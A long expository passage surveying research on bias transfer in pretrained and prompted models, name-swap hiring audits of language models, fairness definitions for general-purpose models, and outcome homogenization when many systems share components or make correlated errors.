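A bias that nobody had planted also transferred. Models trained on ImageNet associate chain-like patterns with its chain-link fence category. Salman and colleagues adapted such a model to CIFAR-10, a set of small images with no fence category. When they overlaid a chain pattern on the test images, the adapted model's answers skewed heavily towards one category, even after full fine-tuning. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 showed no such skew.

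Counterexamples in the task data helped, but only if the model could change enough to learn from them. With yellow squares scattered at random across the task images, full fine-tuning removed the planted bias, but retraining only the top layer did not. In another experiment, the original model had learned to associate men with old age and women with youth. It kept this association after the researchers retrained its top layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women.

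Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They fine-tuned all the layers of a ResNet-50 to recognise 11 attributes in photographs of celebrities, with 1,024 images for each attribute. Some of the networks had first learned to tell men from women, which gave them strongly gendered features, and others had first learned a less gendered task such as detecting hats. The gendered starting point made the results more biased for only 4 of the 11 attributes. The most affected attribute was bags under the eyes, but the difference disappeared when the networks were fine-tuned on about 4,096 images.

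Changing the mix of task images also reduced bias. At first, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the training data, and one model's false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.46. Raising women's share to 30% cut the difference to 0.27 with no loss of performance. Raising it to 40% cut the difference to 0.05 but slightly reduced performance.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can only be part of the explanation, since the chain-link bias survived full fine-tuning. Task data seem to overwrite a bias when they contradict it and training can change the weights responsible for it. The CIFAR-10 images did not contradict the association with fences, and retraining only the top layer did not change the relevant weights.

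Training on equal numbers of examples does not always counteract a bias. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, the pattern of gaps barely changed (a correlation of 0.94). They point out that balancing the numbers does not change how the biographies describe men and women, and the classifier may rely on those descriptions.

### Prompted models

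Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed did not tune the weights. For the bank, the hospital and the employer, prompting avoids the risk that old loan records or hiring decisions will add new bias to the weights, but they also can't use their own data to overwrite the biases already there.

Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple tested this on Llama, Falcon and Mistral models in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024). They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, the pronoun could refer to either occupation, as in "The mechanic phoned the secretary because he was late." In the other half, the grammar determines which occupation the pronoun refers to.

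The model's selection bias for an occupation is how often it picks that occupation when the pronoun is male minus how often it picks it when the pronoun is female. This bias was measured once from the probabilities the model assigned to text continuations, and again from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the two measurements had correlations of at least 0.94. When prompts asked the model to be fair, or to be sexist, the correlations were still 0.92 or higher.

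A correlation measures the pattern of a bias, not its size. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% under a plain multiple-choice prompt, while the correlation was 0.94. The results therefore show that prompted models keep the same stereotypes, though these may be much weaker.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to more prompts and groups. In a question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The supplier's instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, also left the gender pattern almost intact. Average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B.

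Some prompts made a much bigger difference than others. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average bias | Correlation with the bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiple choice | 94.9% | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| With a request to promote gender equality | 94.2% | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original terms | 90.3% | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| With statements such as "most drummers are women" | 96.0% | 9.3% | −0.47 |

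The simple request did little. Replacing terms with neutral placeholders before asking again worked much better, but it left the correlation at 0.95 for Mistral and 0.93 for Falcon. No method worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. (Both papers print identical plain-prompt results for Mistral and Llama 3 8B, to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error.)

This is good evidence that prompting leaves a model's stereotypes in place, but weaker evidence that they spread to unrelated applications. Both measurements put the same sentences through the same weights, so a strong correlation is not surprising. Sivakumar and colleagues claim only correlation, not causation. The size of the bias also depended heavily on whether the sentence made the answer clear. With the plain prompt, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 48.7% on ambiguous sentences and 7.3% on the others. If that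 holds for hiring, the employer should worry most about bias between similarly qualified candidates.

### From association to decision

The models in those experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the upper class in Santiago. In one set of prompts, each model divided 100 points among possible social backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities, based only on a surname. In another, it scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The study changed the surnames on 192 invented applicant profiles and kept everything else the same.

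The associations were often strong. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored elite surnames 62 points higher than common surnames for association with high-status backgrounds, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored them 54 points higher. But when applicants differed only in surname, these models' scores for them differed by an average of only 0.01 and 0.05 points, respectively. Across the eight models, the strength of the association had little correlation with the difference in applicant scores (r = 0.20, p = 0.63), though eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

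In five of the models, any average advantage for elite surnames was within 0.10 standard deviations, the margin that Abdullah X had set in advance as practically small. An advantage of that size can still matter when a decision is selective. If an employer shortlists the top 10% and the scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations would raise a group's chance of making the shortlist from 10% to about 11.9%. The largest advantage among the five models, 0.03, would raise it to only about 10.5%. Two of the other three models gave results too imprecise to show whether the effect was small.

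These results are evidence that a model does not act on every stereotype it has learned. But the profiles gave the models clear evidence about each applicant, much like the WinoBias sentences whose grammar determines the answer. Elite surnames also gave no reliable advantage when the explicit scoring weights were removed from the instructions, but real CVs are messier than invented profiles. Abdullah X also cites earlier audits by An and colleagues and by Nghiem and colleagues in which applicants' names affected language models' hiring recommendations. Whether a stereotype affects decisions therefore probably depends on the model and the task.

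The move from fine-tuning to prompting matters more for consolidation than any one of these numbers. When two employers fine-tune on their own records, much of the bias in each system can come from those records, so the systems may disadvantage different people. If the employers prompt the same model instead, both systems start with the same stereotypes. Where those stereotypes affect decisions, both systems are more likely to disadvantage the same applicant.

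### What a developer can infer from a supplier's bias evaluation

Suppose the supplier of the employer's model publishes a low score for gender bias. If the score comes from a test of associations, it is weak evidence of how the model will rank CVs. A score from a hiring test with matched applicants is much more relevant, but it applies only to the version, prompts and kinds of applicant tested. A test built around American names, for example, would not detect a model's preference for elite Chilean surnames.

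A high score is a useful warning. Because prompted models tend to keep the direction of their biases, a supplier's finding that its model associates engineering with men is a good reason for the employer to check how its application treats women engineers. The finding doesn't show whether the application will be biased, or by how much. If the employer fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions, a low score may no longer apply, because those decisions can bring back a bias that the supplier had removed.

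The employer can test its own application by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. The pairs should include plenty of borderline candidates and should go through the full application, with its real prompt and tools. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs gets two different decisions, the employer can be about 95% confident that names change the decision in fewer than 1% of such cases. It should also submit some CVs twice without changing them, because a model's answers can vary between runs even when the name stays the same. The employer should repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model version changes.

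The employer cannot find every bias by swapping names, or prevent every bias by removing them from CVs, because other words, such as "mother", can also reveal a person's gender. In the study by Steed and colleagues, the classifier recognised male surgeons more often than female surgeons even though the biographies contained no pronouns. The employer therefore also needs to compare how often the application rejects qualified women and qualified men, using real CVs from people it knows to be qualified.

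## What fairness can mean for a model with no fixed task

The employer can compare how often its hiring application rejects qualified women and qualified men because the application makes one kind of decision about a known set of applicants. The supplier can't make that comparison for the model as a whole, since other customers use the same model to write stories, give advice and translate contracts. Researchers developed the standard fairness tests for systems with one task, and they disagree about what should replace those tests for a model with thousands of tasks.

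### Two tests for a loan classifier

Let A be an applicant's group. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay a loan, and Ŷ be 1 if the classifier approves it. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalised odds requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

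Suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds by approving 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whatever their age. In a town where 70% of both younger and older applicants would repay, it approves 69% of each group, so it also satisfies demographic parity. In a second town, 80% of older applicants would repay and 60% of younger ones. The same classifier approves 76% of older applicants and 62% of younger ones, which violates demographic parity. When repayment rates differ between groups, a classifier can satisfy both criteria only if it approves people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate.

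Both tests need an outcome that applicants want and a population in which to count it. Equalised odds also needs a ground truth, which here is whether each person would repay. The bank never learns this about the people it refuses. The table shows how these terms change when one model has several uses.

| Use | Outcome | Population | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening CVs for one job | A place on the shortlist | Applicants for that job | Job performance, known only for people hired |
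| Translating | An accurate translation | Users, or the people the text describes | Partial, since several versions can be right |
| Advising | No answer that is better for everyone | Users, whose groups the supplier rarely knows | Often unknown, even years later |
| Writing stories | None | Users, readers or characters | None |

In translation, there may be no single correct answer to use as ground truth. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which can mean either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Both translations are correct, and one solution is to show the user both. In advice, no one answer is always the favourable outcome. "Yes" is the better answer for someone who applies for a loan, but not for everyone who asks whether to resign. A story has no favourable outcome, and *First-Person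 Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) notes that parity tests apply only where there is a classification decision. Screening job applicants involves all three terms, but only once an employer has chosen a job and received applications for it.

### The impossibility argument

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that a general-purpose large language model (LLM) cannot be fair in the rigorous sense these tests were meant to capture, even by a single nontrivial measure. They give four reasons:

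1. A language model cannot be unaware of sensitive attributes such as gender.
2. Standards of fairness towards the people who produce content can become obsolete.
3. Populations, uses and sensitive attributes vary too much for one model to be fair in all of them.
4. Fair components do not guarantee a fair system.

A bank can try to keep a classifier from using gender by deleting the gender column from its loan records, but ordinary text has no such column. Anthis and colleagues use the example of a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil. Models can also infer a writer's age, location and gender from text that mentions none of them.

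This argument is convincing for training data, but an application can still reduce the influence of race and sex when the model makes a decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with four open models that screened CVs. They found the directions in each model's internal activations that separate Black from White applicants and men from women, then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. Gaps in interview rates fell to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all, even when the applicant's college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it suits hiring better than medicine, where a patient's sex may matter.

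The argument about producers comes from research on search engines. If a user asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, a fair system might give similar shops similar exposure. If the user asks how to roast coffee beans, the model can answer from what it learned on websites without sending anyone to them, so exposure is equal only because no website gets any. This is a good reason to replace exposure as the standard, perhaps with payment or credit, but it doesn't make fairness to writers impossible. The argument also has little bearing on the bank or the hospital.

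The third reason matters most. The two towns are a simple case of it, and Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair across all data distributions. Which attributes are sensitive also depends on the task. The bank should ignore gender, but the hospital may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so deleting gender from the shared weights for the bank would harm the hospital. Individual fairness has the same difficulty, because it needs a measure of which people are alike, and no single measure suits both loans and triage.

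However, a language model could in principle apply different rules to different tasks, because its instructions usually specify the task. It could use gender in triage and ignore it in lending, as a person would. Each deployer (the organisation that puts an application into use) also needs fairness only for the people it serves, whereas the proof covers every possible population. The argument therefore rules out a general certificate of fairness, but not a model that is fair in each of many specified uses. Anthis and colleagues partly accept this, writing that models may eventually be able to follow a general command to apply the kind of fairness that suits the context. They also acknowledge that they did not derive their claims mathematically and that a new framework might avoid the problems.

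They still think much can be done. They want suppliers to share information about how people use their models, so that outsiders can test realistic cases. They recommend evaluating particular uses together with the people affected. Because there are too many uses for people to examine by hand, they also propose using AI to generate and grade tests, but warn that it could reproduce its own blind spots.

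### Why fair parts need not make a fair whole

The fourth reason has the firmest mathematical support. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that classifiers that are fair on their own can form an unfair system. One of its examples can be applied to two lenders. Every older applicant is a medium risk and has a 75% chance of approval at each lender. Half of the younger applicants are strong and certain to be approved, and the other half are weak and have a 50% chance, so each lender approves 75% of both groups.

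| | Approved by one lender | Approved by at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| Older applicants | 75% | 93.75% |
| Younger applicants | 75% | 87.5% |

An older applicant fails twice with probability 0.25², or 6.25%. A weak younger applicant fails twice with probability 0.5², or 25%, and since strong ones never fail, the younger group's average is 12.5%. Two lenders with perfect demographic parity have produced a gap of 6.25 points. (The calculation assumes independent decisions. If both lenders used one model that always gave the same answer, a second application would help nobody.)

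It is debatable whether anyone has been wronged here. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the second application brought all these individuals' chances closer together, so the group test indicates a problem just as the differences between individuals shrink.

In selective hiring, the gap between two candidates' chances can grow when they apply to more than one employer. Suppose they have a 10% and a 12% chance of an offer from each employer, and their qualifications justify a gap of at most 2 points. After two independent applications, their chances of at least one offer are 19% and about 22.6%, a gap of 3.6 points. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding another fair classifier to a fair system keeps it fair if both give everyone at least a 50% chance, a condition that competitive jobs rarely meet.

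Unfairness can also arise when different tasks compete for the same person. Suppose a web page has space for one advertisement. A recruiter bids for half of the equally qualified men and women, while a seller of household goods bids for 60% of the women and 20% of the men and wins whenever both bid. The job advertisement then reaches 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of the women and 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the men, though the recruiter treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to choose one advertiser at random before either bids. If each is equally likely to be chosen, the job advertisement reaches 25% of both groups, but the page shows fewer advertisements overall. If the recruiter instead bids more for women, it may reach more women without children while still losing mothers to the seller. The totals for men and women would then look equal, so a test by gender alone would miss the problem.

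An application built on a foundation model often has several such parts. The employer's application might call the model once to summarise each CV and again to score the summary, then send the ten highest-scoring candidates to a recruiter. Even if the summaries and the scores each pass a fairness test, the employer still has to test the shortlist.

### When groups should be treated differently

Most fairness tests for language models change the group named in a prompt and count any change in the answer as bias. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 such benchmarks and found that a model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on 32 of them. They argue that such scoring rewards mistakes. In one of their questions, a clothing shop bans headwear at work, and the model must choose which item the shop could refuse to let an interviewee wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The correct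 answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

Their alternative, difference awareness, is the ability to recognise when groups should be treated differently. They wrote eight benchmarks, four about facts and four about values. Each has 1,000 questions whose correct answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 whose correct answer treats them alike. Let A be the number of correct distinctions and W the number of times the model distinguishes between groups that it should have treated alike. The two scores are

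DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + W)

The second score, contextual awareness (CtxtAware), penalises a model for drawing distinctions where it shouldn't. A model that made all 1,000 correct distinctions and also 1,000 wrong ones would score 1 on DiffAware but 0.5 on CtxtAware.

Of the ten models tested in 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b were the fairest on two popular older benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Prompts that told a model to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

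Later work suggests that these models had more of the ability than they used. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether the situation justified different treatment before answering. This two-step approach gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They propose that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. But giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final answer.

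Some people would dispute the answers that the value-based benchmarks treat as correct. One benchmark asks whether there should be more effort to increase Black Americans' representation in particular occupations, and an opponent of affirmative action would reject its answer key. Wang and colleagues accept that values differ, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose and not to average across them. Difference awareness therefore doesn't define fairness independently of a task, because every question includes a small task and a judgement about what is right.

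### Fairness to the person using the chatbot

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI observed that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's, so they studied fairness towards the user, which they call first-person fairness. They tested one part of it, whether ChatGPT serves users equally well regardless of the gender or race their names suggest.

They took about 1.1 million first messages from real chats and generated new responses to each as if users with different names had sent it. GPT-4o then compared pairs of responses without knowing which name had received which. The two responses often differ by chance, so the researchers subtracted one rate from another:

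net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit its reverse

Suppose men and women who ask for project ideas each get engineering projects half the time and education projects the other half. In 25% of pairs the man gets engineering and the woman gets education, but in another 25% the reverse happens, so the net rate is zero.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats for all six models. An average can hide higher rates on particular tasks, so the researchers also measured 66 common tasks separately. When users asked for a story, the rate for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in response quality. In the models and tasks they compared, reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, reduced the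 biases by a factor of 3 to 12.

The gender results are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender, but at 0.34 to 0.75 for the three racial comparisons. Changing only the name also misses any disadvantage that comes from how people write, such as poorer answers to users who write in a dialect.

First-person fairness solves part of the problem with the standard tests. It takes the supplier's own users as the population and replaces both outcome and ground truth with a judgement about paired responses. But it covers only people who use the model, so it leaves out the people whose CVs the employer feeds into its application, who never chose to use the model.

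### Hiring audits give different answers

The other main proposal is to test each use separately. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS, 2024) argues that requirements depend on an application's purpose. Automated lending, for example, needs strict fairness tests, while quality control in a factory usually needs less. The paper adds that nobody can systematically describe every input a foundation model might receive, so developers compare such models on benchmarks and can run targeted tests only on the application.

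Audits of hiring suggest that "each use" has to be defined quite narrowly. Karvonen and Marks began with simple tests in which instructions not to discriminate had removed nearly all bias. They kept those instructions and added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% in interview rates when the company was Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps in the study reached 12%, and they consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the applicant's apparent race or gender in 63 cases, and its written reasoning mentioned neither in any of them.

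Bias also varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in name, asking for a yes or no. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment had found among large American employers. The 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

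Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) expected the form of the question to matter in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, because an earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but penalised some when ranking them. They sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. When the candidates in a ranking differed only by name, the models always declared a tie, and when asked, they usually recognised the request as a fairness test. The prompts were minimal, so the results don't show that these models would be fair with the longer prompts that affected older models in Karvonen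 and Marks's study.

Bias can also depend on what the employer asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five mostly older models estimated salaries and recommended jobs for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Average salary estimates were higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, but the recommended jobs differed only slightly in character. Gao and colleagues had found that most newer models favoured women when deciding whom to call back. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Keita and colleagues also varied descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people manager". With identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the recruiter's role, but in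 only one of four in the expert's.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive wording in job adverts lowered six models' scores for women, while wording about cooperation partly reversed the effect. The main cause was an explicit label of the candidate's group, which many real CVs lack.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But when the models compared two CVs, the order in which the CVs appeared significantly affected which one they chose. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. Roy and colleagues conclude that readiness for use is a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts, screening rules and permissions,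 and not of the language model alone.

### What the supplier and the deployer can each do

The supplier is best placed to deal with problems that appear across many uses. It has the chat records needed to test first-person fairness, and it can change the weights. With a closed model, only the supplier can edit internal activations as Karvonen and Marks did. It can also publish the exact prompts and model versions behind its fairness results, so that an employer can judge how closely the tests resemble its own use of the model.

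The deployer controls most of what made the hiring audits' results differ: the advert, the prompt, the answer format and how selective the process is. It also has the applicants and, eventually, some evidence of who was good at the job. It should therefore be responsible for testing the complete hiring system. Mock and colleagues worry that many deployers will skip quality checks because applications built on foundation models are so quick to make.

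Suppliers can also limit their responsibility by contract. Eloundou and colleagues note that OpenAI's usage policies in 2024 prohibited high-stakes automated decisions affecting people's safety, rights or well-being. Such a rule may discourage careless use, but it doesn't help an applicant rejected by a deployer that ignores it.

Many employers buy screening software from a company that uses another company's model. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one such software company, Workday, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A software company that writes the prompts and chooses the answer format for thousands of employers should test those choices itself, since few of its customers can see or change them. Each employer would still need to test the software with its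 own job adverts and applicants.

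## When every system fails the same person

The fairness tests described so far mostly examine one system at a time, but a job applicant usually sends her CV to several employers. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject two of ten strong candidates, an error rate of 20%. If they reject six different people, every candidate still has at least two interested employers, but if they all reject the same two, those two have none. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, use a similar example to argue that researchers should study all the systems a person deals with together.

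### How to measure systemic failure

A systemic failure occurs when every available system fails the same person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a ratio, H, that compares how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

H = observed rate of systemic failure / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k systems. Their product is the expected rate of systemic failure if the systems fail independently. A "failure" can be a wrong answer or, where there is no agreed right answer, a rejection. If H is 1, systemic failure is as common as it would be if the systems failed independently. If H is above 1, it is more common, which is called outcome homogenization. In the hiring example the product is 0.2³, or 0.008, so H is 25 when all three employers reject the same two people and 0 when they reject six different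 ones.

Toups and colleagues report a case in which speech services from Microsoft, IBM and Google tried to identify spoken digits in about 2,000 recordings. Microsoft's service failed on 21.7% of them, IBM's on 25.9% and Google's on 47.2%. The product of these rates is 0.0265, so if the failures were independent, all three services would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, or 53. All three actually failed on 12.9%, or about 258. H is therefore 0.129 / 0.0265, or about 4.9.

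A higher H does not always mean that more people are harmed. On another set of 30,000 spoken digits, the same three companies' services had failure rates of 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3%. All three failed on 0.2% of the recordings, or about 60. If their failures were independent, we would expect fewer than one. H is roughly 200 for this set, although systemic failure was more than 50 times as common in the first set. Accurate systems can reach a much higher H because the expected rate in the denominator is small. Anyone who publishes H should therefore include the rate of systemic failure.

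Bommasani and colleagues suggest another measure for cases where people can choose between systems, as they do with voice assistants. When answers are either right or wrong, it is the rate of systemic failure divided by the failure rate of the best system. For the first set of digits this is 0.129 / 0.217, or 59%. When Microsoft's service failed on a user's recording, there was a 59% chance that both alternatives would fail too. When Google's service, the least accurate, failed, the chance was only 27%. Toups and colleagues also found across their datasets that people whom the most accurate system fails have the fewest alternatives.

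H can also be calculated for groups by replacing each person's failures with the failure rates of their group. This can hide systemic failure. Suppose two systems judge two women and two men, and both systems fail the same woman and the same man. Half of the people suffer systemic failure, where independence predicts a quarter, so H for individuals is 2. But each system fails half of the women and half of the men, so H for groups is 1. An audit by gender would find nothing wrong, even though both systems failed the same two people.

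### Experiments on shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues used H to test their component-sharing hypothesis, that systemic failure increases when systems share parts such as training data or a foundation model.

They first tested the effect of sharing training data, using records of German credit contracts, American law students and respondents to a US Census survey. Each dataset supported two or three prediction tasks about the same people. The Census tasks, for example, were to predict whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. In one condition, the models for all the tasks learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each model learned from a separate sample of the same size, drawn from the same population.

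Sharing the sample generally raised H across four kinds of model, while the models' error rates stayed almost the same, so accuracy alone would hardly have shown the change. There were exceptions, partly because systemic failures are rare and their number varies from run to run. The effect was clearest for small samples, since large samples from one population resemble each other anyway. For the Census data, H was also consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups.

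The experiments on shared foundation models gave mixed results. For images, the tasks were to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Bommasani and colleagues trained some networks from scratch on these photographs and adapted others from CLIP, either by training only a new top layer or by fine-tuning all the weights. The networks trained from scratch had the highest H, followed by those with only a new top layer and then the fully fine-tuned ones. If sharing a model causes homogenization, the networks trained from scratch should have had the lowest H.

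Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the networks trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so. That is plausible, and it means the experiment did not really compare sharing with no sharing, because the networks trained from scratch shared all their training data even though they shared no weights.

For language, the researchers adapted RoBERTa to four tasks, including classifying news articles and detecting hate speech. The tasks had no people in common, so the researchers could calculate H only for groups, which they defined by whether a text used male or female words. Again, training only the top layer gave more homogeneous results than full fine-tuning. A third method, BitFit, changes only 0.08% of the model's parameters but gave about the same result as fine-tuning all of them. The share of parameters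 two applications have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

The finding about the top layer fits what Salman and colleagues found for planted biases, which also survived more often when only the top layer was retrained. The top-layer finding gives some reason to expect prompted applications to be fairly homogeneous too, since prompting changes no weights, but Bommasani and colleagues did not test prompting. They also did not compare several applications of one foundation model with applications of several different foundation models. That comparison would be the most informative about consolidation, because most employers today who could not use the most popular model would use a competitor's rather than train one from scratch.

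### Commercial systems from different companies

Toups and colleagues looked for homogenization in commercial products, using data from an earlier audit that ran from 2020 to 2022. The audit tested nine systems from six companies on eleven datasets. Three systems recognised emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands and three judged whether a text was positive or negative.

On all eleven datasets, both systemic failure and all three systems being right were more common than they would be if the systems failed independently. The systems came from competing companies, so using different suppliers was not enough to make failures independent. The companies may have used similar data or methods, but they published too little about their systems for Toups and colleagues to check.

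Improvements to individual systems did little to help the people whom every system failed. Toups and colleagues examined each case in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, both competitors had also failed on 27% of the errors the system could have corrected, but on only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's system, for example, cut its error rate on one set of reviews by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It correctly classified 78 reviews that all three systems had previously misclassified, but began to fail on 78 others that both competitors also misclassified, so the number of reviews that all three misclassified did not change.

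This is partly to be expected, because a case that three systems get wrong is probably harder than a case that only one gets wrong, and a developer who wants a better average score will gain more by working on the easier cases. But the result is evidence against the idea that systemic failure will disappear as each product improves. No company has much reason to work on these cases in particular, since none can easily see which of its errors its competitors also make.

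Human experts can be homogeneous too. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatology models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, using biopsies to determine which were malignant. The dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'. But on the darkest skin, systemic failure was 8.2 percentage points more common among the models than if their errors were independent, while on the lightest it was 1.5 points less common. The dermatologists' results showed no significant difference by skin colour. Two models and two doctors are too few to establish how either group behaves in general, but the results show that replacing doctors with models can change who is left without a correct diagnosis, even if it reduces homogenization overall.

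### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 language models. Most of their evidence comes from two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This is narrower than H, which measures whether systems fail on the same cases.

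| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The Helm questions each have three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

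Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, and on Helm accuracy had a larger effect than company. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points. An employer that switches from one leading model to another may therefore get less variety than it would expect from changing suppliers.

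Part of this has a fairly innocent explanation. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose them for good reasons, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If a question about the capital of Australia offers Sydney, Lima and Oslo as wrong answers, two models that both miss Canberra will probably both choose Sydney, even if they have nothing else in common.

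Correlated errors matter when one model grades another's answers, and also when many employers use models to select applicants. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions, and simulated markets in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms used language models picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

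That is far above 0.3%, but far below the 75% that would be excluded if all 20 firms used one model that always gave the same ranking, because they would all interview the same quarter of applicants. Using different models thus removed most of the exclusion. When all the firms used models from one company, or the latest model from each company, the exclusion rate was only somewhat higher than with models picked at random.

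The 20% figure does not mean that 20% of applicants were treated wrongly. Random choice is a poor standard for hiring, because employers should all reject applicants who can't do the job. The simulation probably included many unqualified applicants. The CVs came in equal numbers from three clusters of occupations, roughly IT, web development, and consulting and finance, while all the firms in a market were filling the same job. About two thirds of the applicants therefore came from a different cluster than the job.

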